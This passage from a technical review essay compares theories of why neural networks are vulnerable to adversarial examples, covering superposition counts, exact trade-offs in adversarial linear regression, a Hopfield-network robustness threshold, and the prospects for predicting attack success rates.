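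### When robust networks store more features

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a count of effective features. They use a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share p of a layer's total activity, then calculate

```
effective features  =  exp( −Σ p · ln p )
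```

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, the count is only 1.2. Dividing the count by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training raised this count to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with up to four times their original number.

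This result rules out the simple version of the theory but not the mechanism, because a network may become robust in some other way while storing more features. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, whose thousand classes may leave ResNet-18 short of space, so the result may also be compatible with theirs. Both studies rely on sparse autoencoders, whose output depends on how researchers train them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that conclusions about trained models depend on which features researchers measure and what controls they use.

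*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer to store. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity. The design makes this result almost inevitable, because the weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attacker's budget is about 1, a tenth of the typical input's length. Any attack could erase several weak features, so storing them had little value. A test with features closer in size to the attacker's budget would be more informative.

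### Adversarial training that can be solved exactly

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, solved adversarial training exactly for a model that predicts a number y from an input x as a weighted sum, x·θ. The attacker may move x by a total distance of ε. The best move is along θ, so the inner maximum in the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues becomes

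```
½ · ( |y − x·θ|  +  ε · length of θ )²
```

The attacker thus adds a fixed amount, ε times the length of θ, to the size of every error. A developer can reduce this amount by shrinking the weights, but smaller weights fit the data less well.

Suppose the developer shrinks the true weights to a fraction s of their size. If the noise and the weights both have size 1 in the units that Javanmard and colleagues use, the average squared errors are

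```
ordinary error      =  1 + (1 − s)²
error under attack  =  ordinary error + ε²s² + 1.6 · ε · s · √(ordinary error)
```

The second line comes from expanding the square above, and 1.6 is twice the average size of a draw from a standard bell curve. With ε = 0.5, the results are:

| Fraction s of the true weights | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
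| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first gains in robustness add little ordinary error. Shrinking the weights by a fifth raises the ordinary error by 4% and lowers the error under attack by about 10%. Shrinking them further, to 0.52 of their original size, gives the most robust model, but this adds another 0.19 to the ordinary error and removes only 0.09 from the error under attack. More data or compute cannot improve this trade-off, because the calculation already assumes that the developer knows the true weights.

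With limited data, the developer has to estimate the weights. Javanmard and colleagues prove that for very large models, the outcome of adversarial training depends on only five numbers, which a computer can find quickly. The theory closely matched simulations with 1,000 parameters. It also predicts that a moderate amount of adversarial training lowers ordinary error when there are fewer training examples than parameters, but that with ten examples per parameter, increasing the amount soon raises ordinary error.

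Other researchers had already seen adversarial training help neural networks when data were scarce, so the theory explained this effect after the fact. It predicts the direction of the effect in real networks but not its size, and it can't predict the 12-point gap in ordinary accuracy that Bunzel found between robust and ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10. Some kinds of data also don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one.

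*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies both how a model changes during adversarial training and the model that results, when training uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method.

### A threshold from statistical physics

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) derives the size of attack that a different kind of model, the Hopfield network, can withstand. A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Given a damaged pattern, it moves downhill until it reaches a low point, ideally the original pattern. In the thesis, the network has to recover a hidden pattern from many noisy examples. The attacker replaces a share ε of the hidden pattern's entries with entries from one of these examples, to make the network settle on that example instead.

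In networks where each term of the energy involves p entries, the pull toward the hidden pattern is proportional to α·(1 − ε)^(p−1), where α measures the number of examples. (Thériault's general formula has another factor for the noise, which is 1 in the case tested.) The pull toward the single example is proportional to ε^(p−1). Setting the two equal gives the largest attack the network can survive:

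```
ε*  =  α^(1/(p−1)) / ( 1 + α^(1/(p−1)) )
```

With p = 4 and 1,024 entries, α = 1 means about 175,000 examples, and the network withstands an attacker who replaces up to half of the entries. With eight times as many examples, the limit rises to two thirds. The formula agreed well with simulations when the attacker used a typical example, and fairly well when the attacker used the example most similar to the hidden pattern. In the theory, random changes of the same size have almost no effect.

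The formula also shows that more examples help because they all pull toward the hidden pattern, while the attacker has only one example pulling the other way. Thériault suggests that something similar could make larger networks more robust. That is speculative, and the language models that Howe and colleagues tested did not reliably become harder to attack as they grew. The thesis also covers only one kind of attack on this network, without adversarial training.

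### Rivals or different cases

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the explanations cover different things. Linearity explains how tiny changes can add up, non-robust features explain what a network detects in them, and superposition explains why unrelated features affect one another. Concentration of measure concerns the shape of the data, and Bubeck and Sellke's bound concerns the number of parameters, so both could apply alongside any of the other explanations.

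The two sides disagree about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelled images, arguing that the alterations contain interfering mixtures of useful features. Both sides expect the new network to learn from those images, so the experiment can't decide between them.

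Experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that more than one cause is sufficient to produce adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust by changing only the training images. Stevinson and colleagues removed adversarial examples from small networks by giving each class its own dimension, without changing the kind of data. Neither the training images nor shared dimensions seem to be needed to explain Nakkiran's adversarial examples.

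This matters for any law because, as Stevinson and colleagues note, attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change. If a defence removes that weakness, attacks exploit the one requiring the next smallest change, and the old law no longer describes the attacks that succeed. Someone who knew several causes and could measure each could predict when this happens. So far, researchers can do that only in models simple enough to solve.

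### A number before the measurement

Several explanations make numerical predictions for simple models: the error rate of a linear classifier, the trade-off in linear regression and the threshold of a Hopfield network. In each case, the tests used the kind of model the formula was derived for, so they confirm the mathematics more than the explanation.

For trained image classifiers, the closest thing to such a prediction is the pattern of side effects that Stevinson and colleagues calculated from the final weights. The pattern was testable, and it was mostly wrong for wider layers. It also doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed. Cubuk and colleagues derived an exponent for tiny changes but not the factor that separates robust networks from fragile ones. Biroli's energy barriers correctly predicted success rates at new temperatures, but they describe repeated attempts on language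 models, and Biroli had to estimate the sizes of the barriers from earlier attacks.

None of these explanations has yielded the robust accuracy at 8/255 of an image classifier that hasn't yet been attacked, or the exponents that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted. Predicting jailbreaks is further off still, although superposition should be common in language models. Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 internal dimensions. To make a forecast from superposition, researchers would have to measure how the features overlap, calculate from that how often a given attack should succeed, and publish the figure before anyone ran the attack.
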